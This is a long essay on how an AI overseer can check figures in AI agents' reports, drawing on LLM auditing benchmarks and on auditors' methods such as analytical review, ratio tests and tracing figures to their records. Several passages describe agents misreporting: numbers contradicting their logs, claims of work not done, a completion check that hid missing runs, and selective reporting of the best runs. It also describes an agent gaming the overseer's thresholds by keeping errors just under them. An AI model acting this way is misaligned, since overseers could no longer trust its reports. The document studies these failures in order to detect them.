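Recall rose while the false positive rate fell, so the better prompts didn't simply make the model flag less often. Results still depended on the model, and GPT-4o mini flagged 79.2% of the clean backtests even with the last prompt. Small changes in wording also affected results. When the researchers told DeepSeek that it was a "skeptical reviewer" instead of an auditor, its false positive rate rose from 0% to 10.4%.

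A list of flaws reduced false alarms for Ulesov and colleagues, but Panda's checklist may have caused them. A likely reason is that everything on the list of flaws is a fault whenever it occurs, while some relations on Panda's checklist fail in correct statements. An overseer's checklist should therefore include only relations that must hold for the lines shown.

The backtests are synthetic and their flaws are in method, so these rates don't apply to errors in sums. The note about clean backtests was also true, since half of the items were clean. An overseer shouldn't believe the same note about a batch of mostly wrong reports.

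### Errors that nothing on the page contradicts

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect recall was partly due to a flaw in the test. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Its explanations sometimes included these decimals as a reason for suspicion.

When Panda rounded the inserted errors like the other figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors. It still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda didn't report results with rounded errors for the other models, so their recall on realistic documents is probably lower than the table shows.

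Even 79% is hard to interpret. If the program raises Cisco's inventory by 2%, the three visible current assets don't add up to the total, but they didn't before the change either, so this addition can't reveal the error. Panda removed the cases in which the altered figure was hidden, but a visible altered figure may still contradict nothing else on the page.

The program with 15 relations found only 2 of the 16 arithmetic errors in the model comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 found all 16 before rounding. Some of those 16 may have been impossible to find by calculation. If so, some of the 13 errors that Claude Sonnet 4 missed after rounding may have been impossible to find that way too, and its score of 79% would understate how well it did on the errors a reader could find. If it found errors that calculation can't reveal, it may have remembered the real figures from its training data, which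 Panda can't rule out.

A fair test would label each case as consistent, inconsistent or undetermined, based on what the visible figures imply, and would score all three answers. A test that counted only false alarms would reward a model that always answered "undetermined", since it would never raise one.

### From rates to alarms

Forty-three clean statements are too few to show that a model almost never raises false alarms. With zero false alarms in *n* clean cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Panda uses is

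*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For 43 cases, this is 3.84 / 46.84, or 8.2%, so Claude Sonnet 4's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 8.2%.

That range matters when errors are rare. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and we assume here that the benchmark's rates apply to these reports.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
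|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 50 | 905 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as observed | 79% | 0% | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, upper bound | 79% | 8.2% | 40 | 78 | 34% |

Someone who follows up GPT-4.1's alarms has to check 955 of 1,000 reports. With Claude Sonnet 4, they check between 40 and 118 and miss about 10 errors. The recall is also uncertain. The same kind of interval for 49 out of 62 runs from 67% to 87%, which means catching between 34 and 44 of the 50 errors.

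For at least half of the alarms to be real at a recall of 79%, there can be at most 39.5 false alarms in 950 clean reports, a rate of about 4.2%. By the formula above, a checker would have to check about 89 clean statements with no false alarms to support the claim that its rate is that low. That is roughly twice as many clean statements as FinVerBench contains.

The assumption that 5% of reports contain an error may be too low for some documents. To compare with their own collection, He and colleagues counted 187 errors in 50 real financial documents, and about 33 of the errors required reasoning across the document. If half of the 1,000 reports contained an error, Claude Sonnet 4 would find 395 of them and raise at most 41 false alarms. GPT-4.1 would find all 500 and raise 477 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be real even though it barely distinguished reports with errors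 from reports without them.

A second model could sort the alarms before a person sees them, but it may simply agree with the first. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed the work of a chain of agents and was told there might be no defect. In the chains that used Claude, the auditor blamed an agent in 62.6% of defect-free cases in which another agent had already raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect.

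### Results on later models

Newer models have replaced those that Panda tested, and repeating the experiment on them would give the best evidence. The nearest substitute is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), in which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They had AI reviewers read both the altered papers and a clean copy of each. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

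On the clean astrophysics papers, only 3.4% of GPT-5.5's flags were clearly false when it had detailed instructions. This doesn't contradict its result in FinVerBench, where it flagged every clean statement, because Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of *flags* that are false, not the share of clean papers that receive a false flag. A reviewer that made 20 valid points and one false accusation about every paper would score under 5% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

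Their measure suits real papers, which already contain mistakes before any are planted. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a trial in which a model listed six problems in a document. None of the six had been planted, and nobody had checked whether they were real. FinVerBench avoids much of this uncertainty because its core relations hold by construction.

The rate of false alarms also depended on the kind of flag. Zubeldia and colleagues' panel judged 3% of flags about general issues clearly false, but for flags about mathematics the figure was 30% in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers. Authors often leave out steps in a derivation, so some of these false alarms may resemble the one about Cisco, though the study didn't test this.

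The detection rates are relevant to whether noticing conflicts between numbers is a separate ability. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80.0% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 66.7% of the general ones. The numerical errors included swapped digits and percentages that add up to more than 100%. On financial documents, by contrast, GPT-4o found a larger share of the general errors than of the numerical ones.

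The best system also changed with the type of error, as we would expect if finding each type took a separate ability. Claude Code with detailed instructions found 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 80.0% for the researchers' own system, Skepthical. On general issues, Skepthical found 82.2% and Claude Code 55.6%. However, this reversal may reflect differences in design, because Skepthical combines models from three companies, while Claude Code used only Claude and wrote its own scripts to check numbers. The severity of the errors also wasn't matched across types.

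### Earlier audit tests

Older benchmarks mostly show how models performed in 2024 and 2025, but their designs are still useful. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 financial statements and synthetic lists of the transactions behind them. One kind of planted error was a missing row. Every correct statement in FinVerBench also has missing rows, but in this study the models could use the transactions to work out which rows should be there.

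Both models correctly classified every statement as correct or faulty. These perfect scores are suspicious because the published prompt describes the input as an incorrect statement. If the researchers also used this prompt for the correct statements, the models' answers contradicted that description every time. If they used a different prompt, its wording may have revealed the answer.

Finding the error was harder. GPT-4 identified the row containing the error in 73.7% of statements with a single error, but it met the standard at every stage, including correcting the statement, in only 4.1%. The paper's text puts GPT-4's accuracy at naming the type of error at about 50%, but its tables give 89.9% for single errors and 75.2% for multiple ones.

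*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors, using 1,102 test cases across three tasks. The cases came from violations that an industry body, the Data Quality Committee, had recorded in company filings. In the numerical task, a model had to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been. The best of 13 models got 13.86% right. Calculation errors made up 70% to 83% of most models' failures.

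GPT-4o did much better at a task about structure, choosing the right one of three labels for a faulty relationship between two items 91.8% of the time. But the researchers limited answers to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) and told the models to give only the final values, so the models had to calculate without writing down any steps, after reading inputs that averaged more than 35,000 tokens. These conditions may have contributed to the gap, so it may not be another divide between understanding relations and doing sums.

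*AUDITFLOW* (2026) tested newer models on the same numerical task, using 1,000 recorded violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 68.6% right. A system that combined it with conventional checking programs reached 87.7%, only one point more than a version with the checkers alone. In a smaller test with GPT-6.1-sol, removing the checkers lowered the score by 60 points. Even with a recent model, much of the accuracy evidently still comes from conventional programs. Since every case was a recorded violation, the results don't include a false positive rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the models that flagged all of Panda's clean statements.

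### Stating which lines make up a total

Company filings often contain the information that would have prevented the false alarm about Cisco. A machine-readable filing includes a file that specifies which items make up each total and whether each is added or subtracted. The auditing task in *Herculean* (2026) gives an agent access to these relations and allows it to answer that the reported value is correct. FinVerBench's abbreviated statements omit some lines and do not include this file.

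Knowing the relations isn't enough if the overseer has to search through many of them at once. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real financial statements with explicit accounting rules. The models did well when checking one given rule, but much worse when they had to identify which of several rules a statement had broken, or find several violations together. An overseer may therefore do better with one relation per call, though this takes more calls.

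An agent could attach a similar list to its own report. For version A, the list would need only one line, stating that total revenue is the sum of North, South and West, with no other items. The list could be wrong, so the overseer should check it against the company's records where it can. If the agent can't supply a list, the overseer needs other data, such as the number of units sold, to judge whether unlisted sales of $90,000 are plausible.

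## Comparing figures with what other data lead one to expect

The number of units sold can help an overseer judge whether the sales report has left out a web shop, but only if the overseer knows which sales the count covers. At last year's average price of $30.00, this year's 29,900 units would bring in $897,000, which is exactly the sum of the three regions' sales. If the count covers every unit the company sold, it leaves no units to account for another $90,000 of sales, and the stated total of $987,000 is probably wrong. If the agent counted only the regions' units, the report may still have left out a web shop, because the shop's units would be missing from the count too.

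Auditors call this analytical review. They use other data to estimate what a figure should be, then investigate if the reported figure differs enough from the estimate. The practice is older than most auditing standards. *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence* (Kinney and Haynes, 1990) reproduces a 1939 instruction from the accounting firm Haskins & Sells to compare operating accounts across months and years, compute the significant ratios and investigate every material difference.

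Unlike a column's total, which must equal the sum of its parts, revenue only has to be close to units sold times last year's price, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### Four steps, applied to version B

*International Standard on Auditing 520* and its US counterpart, the PCAOB's AS 2305, both describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. Form an expectation of the figure from reliable data.
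2. Set a threshold, the largest difference that needs no investigation.
3. Compare the two figures and investigate any larger difference.
4. Evaluate the explanation against other evidence.

In Version B, the agent raised the West's sales so that the column adds up to 987. This version passes every footing test but does less well under the four steps.

The company sells one product and its list prices didn't change, so the overseer would expect revenue of 29,900 × $30.00 = $897,000. It might set the threshold at 2% of that, about $18,000. The reported $987,000 differs by $90,000, five times the threshold. It works out to $33.01 per unit, up from $30.00 last year.

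The overseer then asks the agent why, and the agent answers that the company stopped giving discounts. That could raise the average price while list prices stayed the same. But it would explain the whole difference only if last year's average discount was at least 9.1% (1 − 30.00 / 33.01). If the records show a discount of 3%, ending it would raise revenue by about $27,700 and leave $62,300 unexplained.

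ACCA's *Analytical procedures* advises auditors to seek an explanation for the full difference between the reported and expected figures, not just the part above the threshold. But Veno (2025), in *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures*, lists common failings by auditors, such as only recording that management attributed a difference to seasonality.

The test becomes sharper with more detail. If the warehouse can supply units by region, the overseer can compute three ratios.

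| Region | Units | Sales in version B | Revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 13,733 | $412,000 | $30.00 |
| South | 9,567 | $287,000 | $30.00 |
| West | 6,600 | $288,000 | $43.64 |

The same $90,000 is 10% of the company's expected revenue but 45% of the West's. According to AS 2305, comparisons by month, location or line of business usually detect more than annual or company-wide ones.

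This comparison depends on an accurate unit count. If the agent had raised the count too, as in the example of the undelivered order, the ratio would look normal. Auditors using AS 2305 therefore consider whether the data behind an expectation came from people independent of those responsible for the figure. Similarly, an AI overseer should get the count from the warehouse system, not from the agent's report.

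### Forming the expectation before seeing the figure

ACCA recommends setting the expectation and the threshold before computing the difference. Someone who has already seen the difference can choose a threshold that accepts it. Seeing the reported figure also shifts the expectation towards it, as the experiments on anchoring showed.

A related fault is to build the expectation from the company's own figure, which the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, calls circular auditing. The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes a June 2024 proposal to forbid it, which hasn't become a standard. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the regulator's new leaders had dropped nearly all of its pending projects. The November agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* doesn't include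 a replacement for AS 2305, so that older standard remains in force.

Version B shows how easily an overseer could go round in this circle. If a program hides the total but leaves in the claim that revenue grew almost 10%, the overseer can work its way back to about 987. If the program hides both, the regional figures still add up to 987. All of them have to go before the first call to the model, which could then run like this:

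1. The overseer receives last year's revenue, both years' unit counts and the price list. It states an expected revenue, a threshold and the main things that could make the expectation wrong.
2. A program restores the reported figure and computes the difference.
3. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the overseer lists the errors that could have caused it and says what else each would have changed.
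4. Only then does it ask the agent for an explanation.

Some evidence supports asking about weaknesses in the first step. In an experiment reported in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, auditors who had to evaluate a procedure's weaknesses before calculating its result judged it to be weaker than auditors who didn't. The same prompt had no effect on graduate auditing students, apparently because they knew less about what makes an expectation precise. Language models are trained on a great deal of accounting text, but it is not known whether they would respond like the auditors or like the students.

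The third step follows Kinney and Haynes, who, like Bell and Wright, wanted auditors to think of possible errors before asking management. If the cost of goods sold is unexpectedly low, for example, the company may have failed to record purchases made on credit, which would also make its debts to suppliers look low. Or it may have overvalued its closing stock, which would make stock look high. An auditor who starts by asking management may hear about better stock control, find some evidence of it, attribute too much of the difference to it and stop looking for other causes.

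### How large a difference matters

The threshold depends on materiality. An error is material if correcting it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors treat errors below 5% as immaterial.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts a percentage threshold as a first step but not as the whole test, because a small error can hide a change in a trend, turn a loss into a profit, help managers earn a bonus or conceal a broken loan condition. SEC staff also expect investors to care if managers deliberately misstate earnings by an amount just under the threshold.

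The sales report illustrates the first of these reasons. If the agent had stated a total of 905 instead of the correct 897, the error would be only 0.9%. But revenue would appear to have grown by 0.6% when it had fallen by 0.3%, misleading a reader who cares whether the company is growing.

The point about deliberate errors also applies to AI agents. If an overseer ignores gaps below 5%, an agent that has this information, or that developers have trained against the overseer, could learn to keep its errors at 4.9%. Several small errors can also add up to a large one, so the SEC staff want companies and auditors to consider misstatements together as well as separately.

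One remedy is to add a second rule that the overseer recompute each headline claim using the figure it expected, and flag any claim that reverses. This works for version B, where growth of 9.7% becomes a slight fall. It can't settle the case of 905, because an expected figure of 897, plus or minus 18, allows anything from a fall of 2.3% to growth of 1.7%. The ratio test is therefore too imprecise to show whether revenue rose.

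In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed tightening the threshold in its standard on analytical procedures. According to the AUASB's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the threshold would not be allowed to exceed performance materiality, which auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they don't find. The consultation is still open.

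### Receivables, margins and the Beneish score

Forensic accountants, who investigate suspected fraud, use a few standard ratios. Two of the most common are

- gross margin = (revenue − cost of goods sold) / revenue;
- days' sales in receivables = receivables / revenue × 365, roughly how long customers take to pay.

To apply them to the sales report, we need two more invented facts. Each unit costs the company $18, and customers really owed it $74,000 at the end of both years. We can compare version B, where the wrong figure exists only in the agent's report, with a fraud in which someone enters a fake $90,000 sale in the accounts. Nobody will pay for that sale, so receivables rise to $164,000.

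| Measure | Last year | Version B | Invented sale in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per unit | $30.00 | $33.01 | $33.01 |
| Gross margin | 40.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Days' sales in receivables | 30 | 27 | 61 |

Checking receivables exposes the fraud but not the agent's error. In version B, receivables come from correct records and don't change, so customers seem to be paying slightly faster. An overseer that checked only the receivables ratio, because it is a well-known warning sign, would pass version B.

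Comparing gross margins reveals both here, but only because we assumed a steady cost per unit. *International Standard on Auditing 520* treats such a comparison as weaker evidence for revenue than a prediction from physical quantities. Its example of strong evidence is rental income predicted from the number of apartments, the rents and the vacancy rate, provided the auditor has verified each one. Checking revenue per unit is closer to this kind of prediction.

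Messod Beneish, an accounting researcher, combined several such ratios into one score in 1999:

M = −4.84 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

Apart from TATA, each term is an index that compares two years and equals 1 if nothing has changed:

- DSRI: receivables relative to sales, this year over last;
- GMI: gross margin, last year over this;
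- AQI: the share of assets other than current assets and property, plant and equipment, this year over last;
- SGI: sales, this year over last;
- DEPI: the rate of depreciation, last year over this;
- SGAI: selling and administrative costs relative to sales, this year over last;
- LVGI: debt relative to assets, this year over last.

TATA is the part of profit that hasn't arrived as cash, divided by total assets. It is one input to the Beneish M-score, for which a common cut-off is −1.78. A company with a higher M-score may be manipulating its earnings.

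For the invented sale, the receivables index is

DSRI = (164 / 987) / (74 / 900) = 2.02.

A company in which nothing changed, with a TATA of zero, would score −2.48. The doubled receivables index adds 0.920 × 1.02, or about 0.94. Including the smaller effects of sales growth and gross margin, and holding everything else neutral, the score is −1.52, which is above the cut-off. Version B scores −2.54, slightly better than the unchanged company. Its receivables index falls to 0.91, and its higher gross margin also lowers the score, because Beneish treated falling margins as a reason to manipulate.

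The score is therefore suited to detecting managers who distort a company's accounts, as Beneish intended, but it is a poor check on an agent that later copies or alters a figure.

Beneish's model also raises many false alarms. In the data he used to fit it, the model flagged roughly three quarters of manipulators and around 15% of other companies. If 100 companies in 10,000 manipulate their earnings, those rates give 75 real alarms and about 1,485 false ones. An overseer could use the score to decide which reports to read first, but not to reject any of them.

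### Leading digits

Benford's law is another well-known forensic tool. In many large collections of figures, the share that begins with the digit *d* is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

When values spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, about 30.1% begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. This is because the distance from 1 to 2 on that scale is much longer than the distance from 9 to 10. People who invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

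The law fails when the values cover a narrow range, when someone has assigned them (as with invoice numbers) or when a rule creates clusters, such as a minimum charge or prices set just below a round number. Genuine invoices from the company in the sales report could easily depart from it. If its customers always order between 100 and 299 units at $30, its invoices run from $3,000 to $8,970, and none starts with 1 or 2.

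The first-digit test also needs far more figures than a summary contains. Version B, for example, has only four sales figures for this year. Even 1,000 invoices may not be enough, because the share beginning with 1 varies by chance, staying within about 2.8 percentage points of its expected value in 95% of cases. If 50 of the invoices were invented, with first digits spread evenly from 1 to 9, that share would fall by only about one point. The test is better at finding a fraudster who repeats one kind of figure, such as payments of $9,900 to stay below a $10,000 approval limit.

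An overseer should therefore run Benford's test in code, and only on complete transaction records that are expected to follow Benford's law. The result would be almost meaningless for a table in a report.

### How auditors first notice errors

The best-known evidence in favour of analytical review comes from Hylas and Ashton, who in 1982 studied 281 errors that had required adjustments on 152 audits. Analytical review had first alerted the auditors to about 27% of the errors. A later study by Wright and Ashton covered 368 proposed adjustments on 186 audits by one large firm. Three inexpensive methods (analytical review, questions to the client and expectations based on the previous year's errors) first revealed about half of these errors.

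In *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, Messier described accounting firms competing for clients, largely on price, and looking for more efficient ways to audit. He warned that if the new methods found fewer errors than the old ones, auditors would have to accept more risk.

These percentages don't resolve that worry, because they cover only the errors that auditors found. Kinney and Haynes call such figures one-sided. Analytical review signalled about 76 of the 281 errors. If the same audits had missed another 281, and analytical review had signalled none of those, its recall would have been at most about 14%, not 27%. Nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed, so we can't calculate its recall from the study. We can't calculate a false positive rate either, because nobody counted the odd ratios that turned out not to come from errors.

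### When the explanation undoes the test

In an example by Kinney and Haynes, analytical review can miss an error because the expectation fails to signal it, or because the auditor accepts an innocent explanation after it is signaled. They assumed that 40% of accounts contain an error just large enough to be intolerable. The table applies their assumed probabilities to 100 accounts.

| Outcome | 40 accounts with an error | 60 correct accounts |
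|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 5 | 30 |
| Accepted after an explanation | 15 | 22.5 |
| Rejected | 20 | 7.5 |

The auditor misses only 5 of the 40 errors when comparing the figures. It then accepts explanations for another 15, so the share of all accounts it wrongly accepts rises from 5% to 20%.

Before the auditor hears any explanations, the test has a recall of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 50%. Afterwards, recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 12.5%. The measure *d′*, which captures how well the test tells bad accounts from good ones regardless of how readily it flags them, is 1.15 in both cases. In this example, listening to explanations adds no information, because the auditor could have got the same result by ignoring them all and choosing a higher threshold.

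The probabilities in this example are invented, and good explanations backed by evidence should do better. But the example still gives a standard for an overseer that questions an agent, which is that the conversation helps only if it raises *d′*. Fewer false alarms afterward aren't enough to show that it helped, since a stricter threshold would have reduced them too.

A true explanation can also mislead. In another of their examples, labour costs are $10 higher than expected, materials cost $10 less, and a counting error lowers costs by another $10, so the total is $10 lower than expected. An auditor trying to explain the low total will find the cheaper materials, which account for exactly $10, and stop. The auditor won't look for the higher labour costs, because they would make the low total harder to explain. An overseer can guard against this mistake by listing all known increases and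 decreases before checking whether they explain the difference.

US inspectors have also seen auditors fail earlier in the procedure. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* quotes the regulator's chair at the time of the 2024 proposal as saying that some auditors formed overly vague expectations and others never decided how large a difference would need investigating. Software can easily prevent the second failure by hiding the reported figure until the overseer has entered a threshold.

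### Revenue against shops, staff and industry growth

Fraud is harder to detect than error, because the person who changes one figure can change others to match. AS 2305 warns that managers may make adjustments that distort the relations an auditor is analysing, so analytical procedures alone are poorly suited to finding fraud. Veno cites a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which external auditors first detected only 3% of occupational frauds, while 5% were discovered by accident. However, occupational fraud includes many small thefts that an audit of a company's accounts isn't designed to find.

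Physical quantities may be harder to fake than entries in the accounts. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) compares growth in a company's financial results with growth in public measures of such quantities, including the number of shops, warehouse space and the number of employees. For version B, with units as the measure, the gap between the two growth rates is 9.7% − (−0.3%), or 10 percentage points.

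Brazel and colleagues found a significantly larger gap at companies that had committed fraud than at honest competitors. The gap also helped to identify fraud when they added it to a model that already included other known warning signs. However, a difference between group averages doesn't show how many frauds a given cut-off would catch or how many honest companies it would flag.

According to a later paper by Brazel and Jones, *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, industry data, physical measures and cash flows were all better for assessing fraud risk than the previous year's balances or relations within the client's own accounts. The best single indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. Yet the auditors they surveyed were less likely to use the better benchmarks. Brazel and Schmidt (2019), in *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower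 Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies*, cite earlier research suggesting that auditors on average aren't good at spotting gaps between revenue and physical measures.

An AI overseer could collect such data cheaply, since job listings, shop locators and industry statistics are often public. This is probably its biggest advantage over a human auditor with a limited budget. But an overseer that sees only the report can only compare the company's own figures with each other, and Brazel and Jones found such comparisons to be among the weaker benchmarks.

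### Counting coffee at Luckin

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, shows what can be inferred from public ratios and why independent data matter. For the third quarter of 2019, it reported revenue of about 1.54 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Its number of shops had roughly tripled, so revenue per shop had about doubled.

That is a large gap of the kind Brazel and colleagues studied, but it had a plausible explanation. Luckin was a young company, and new shops often start half empty and fill up as customers discover them. A ratio test on its public figures would have flagged the gap but not shown what caused it.

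Luckin also reported selling an average of 444 items per shop per day. Dividing its revenue by its item count would have revealed little, because invented sales had inflated both. Checking the figure required a count from outside the company. In January 2020, the investment firm Muddy Waters published an anonymous report for which more than 1,500 people had watched and filmed shops, covering 981 full days of trading. They counted an average of 263 items per shop per day.

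If the count was representative, about 41% of the reported items didn't exist (1 − 263 / 444). Luckin denied the accusations at first, but its own investigation later found that about 0.70 billion yuan of the quarter's revenue, or 45%, was fictitious. The two percentages are closer than one would expect, since the observers saw only a sample of shops and didn't count over exactly the same period.

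No overseer would order such a count for an ordinary report, but the case shows why the simpler check comes first. Revenue per shop, which is easy to calculate, was enough to justify a closer look. The more laborious count then produced a result that the shops' newness could not explain.

### Language models as analytical reviewers

No published study seems to have directly tested language models on this procedure, in which a model forms an expectation without seeing the reported figure, commits to a threshold and then evaluates an explanation. The closest test is the profit task in AuditFraudBench, but it includes no good explanations, so it can't show whether a model would accept one. In FinVerBench, the models saw the reported figures from the start.

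Regulators are also at an early stage. The PCAOB's staff plan to write guidance on how companies and their auditors use "super intelligence" (the agenda's term).

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence from human auditors is the best available guide, though it applies better to some steps than to others. A program can compute a ratio equally well for a human or an AI reviewer. It is much less certain how strongly a fluent explanation influences a language model that has already committed to a threshold.

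### Honest change also breaks ratios

The main objection to analytical review is that most unusual ratios have innocent causes, such as a price rise or a new customer. Agents may write reports mostly when something has changed, in which case an overseer that flags every unusual ratio would flag most of the reports it reviews.

The objection is right about fixed thresholds. If average prices at honest companies like the one in the sales report vary from year to year along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4%, a threshold of 2% would flag 62% of the companies, while a threshold of 8% would flag fewer than 5%. The higher threshold would still flag Version B, which has a gap of 10%, but it would miss about 77% of errors that overstate revenue by 5%.

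More detailed figures can recover much of this loss. If prices in the three regions vary independently, a standard deviation of 4% for the company implies one of about 6.6% for each region. An error equal to 5% of the company's revenue is almost 23% of the West's. A threshold of about 16% for each region keeps the chance of any false alarm in the report below 5% and raises the chance of catching such an error in the West from 23% to about 84%.

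In computer simulations, Law and Willett (*The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*) also found that noise made analytic review procedures worse at detecting errors. More detailed modelling of the process behind the data seemed to compensate.

Honest changes also tend to leave traces in more than one place. A price rise should appear in the price list and on invoices, and a new customer should have a contract and an address. A wrong figure in a report lacks such supporting records unless somebody invents them too. When a ratio differs from what other data suggest, the overseer can therefore ask for a specific document and raise an alarm only if that document is missing or explains too little of the difference.

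Comparing figures with expected values works best for stable businesses with several years of comparable data. It works less well for a company in its first year, and for much scientific research, where no past ratio exists and a surprising result may be the whole point of the work. For research, an overseer might compare a result with similar published ones, but it should expect many honest results to differ from them.

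Even in a stable business, an overseer can't tell from a ratio which of its two figures is wrong. The West's revenue of $43.64 per unit shows that its sales and unit count don't fit together. The agent may have inflated the sales, or the warehouse may have undercounted the units.

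## Tracing a figure to the work that produced it

Suppose an overseer asks why version B implies a price of $33.01 per unit, and the agent responds by raising the unit count instead of correcting the sales. The resulting version C keeps version B's sales figures but raises the West's units from 6,600 to 9,600 and the company's total from 29,900 to 32,900.

| Check on version C | Calculation | Result |
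|---|---|---|
| Footing | 412 + 287 + 288 = 987 | Passes |
| Growth claim | 987 / 900 − 1 = 9.7%, against "almost 10%" | Passes |
| Revenue per unit | 987,000 / 32,900 = $30.00, the same as last year | Passes |
| West's sales against the sales records | 288, against 198 | Fails by 90 |

As with the undelivered $90,000 order, the overseer can't find the error by calculating from the figures on the page. It needs the sales records, which still list the West's sales as $198,000.

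### Two directions

*Tracing* here means following a reported figure back to the record or run that produced it. Auditors often call this *vouching*, and some of them use "tracing" only for the opposite direction, from the records to the report. ACCA's *The audit of assertions* explains both directions with sales as the example:

- *From report to record*: the auditor picks entries in the sales account and looks for the invoice, dispatch note and customer order behind each one. This finds sales that never happened.
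- *From record to report*: the auditor picks customer orders and follows them forward to the dispatch note, the invoice and the sales account. This finds sales that someone left out.

Tracing each figure in the report back to its record exposes version C as soon as the overseer looks up the West, but it would miss an omission. Suppose the company also had a web shop with sales of $90,000, and the agent left out both the shop's sales and its units. The report would list regional sales of 412, 287 and 198, total sales of 897, and 29,900 units. Each regional figure would match its record, the column would add up, and revenue per unit would be $30.00. To find the missing shop, the overseer would have to go through every account in the sales ledger and check that the report includes it.

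That list must come from outside the report. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian standards board AUASB, describes a test for omissions as selecting items that ought to be in a figure and investigating whether they are. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, Claude Fable 5, that started from the wrong list. The agent had planned to run certain experiments at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the list from that script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

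Omissions can also make good results look better than they are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by Owen (2026) in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Every submitted number would trace to a real run, so only someone who started from the full list of runs would notice how many the agents had discarded.

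### Where agents' unsupported numbers come from

*Into the Unknown* is the benchmark in which an AI judge passed only 21 of 135 papers for integrity. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed fifteen follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents received the original papers, code and data, and carried out the follow-ups. Their instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

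Most agents broke it. Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, 90 didn't match their own code, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. (A paper could fail in several ways.)

The benchmark paper gives one agent's pass rate on a set of criteria as 51.76% in a table but 52.55% in the text. Some passages also refer to 105 submissions, the number that seven agents would produce, so these passages probably come from an earlier draft. A tie-out is enough to find the mismatch, but a reader would need the grading files to be sure which value is right.

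Alfaqeeh and colleagues investigated whether the agents behind these results had invented their numbers or taken real ones from the wrong place. They began with the 540 judgments that the benchmark's creators had released, four for each paper, all by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra. The judge had found a mismatch between paper and code in 52% of the criteria on that subject, and an untraceable number in 38% of the criteria on numbers. It almost never found results typed into the code by hand (1%). Typical failures were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had made nine.

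The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
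| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, or a mistake in extracting the number | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The researchers had deliberately sampled extra numbers that their own checking program had approved. After they corrected for this, the share was 81%.

In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. In another, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat. A third paper reported that a technique increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching entry recorded that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

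The six numbers that annotators couldn't find weren't necessarily made up either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others without saving them.

An agent could produce version C accidentally, through the same kind of mistake. Suppose the company's sales plan projected 9,600 units and $288,000 in sales for the West, and the agent copied those figures instead of the actual ones. Its report would pass every check of internal consistency, because whoever wrote the plan had already made sales equal to units times price.

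### Checking the source as well as the value

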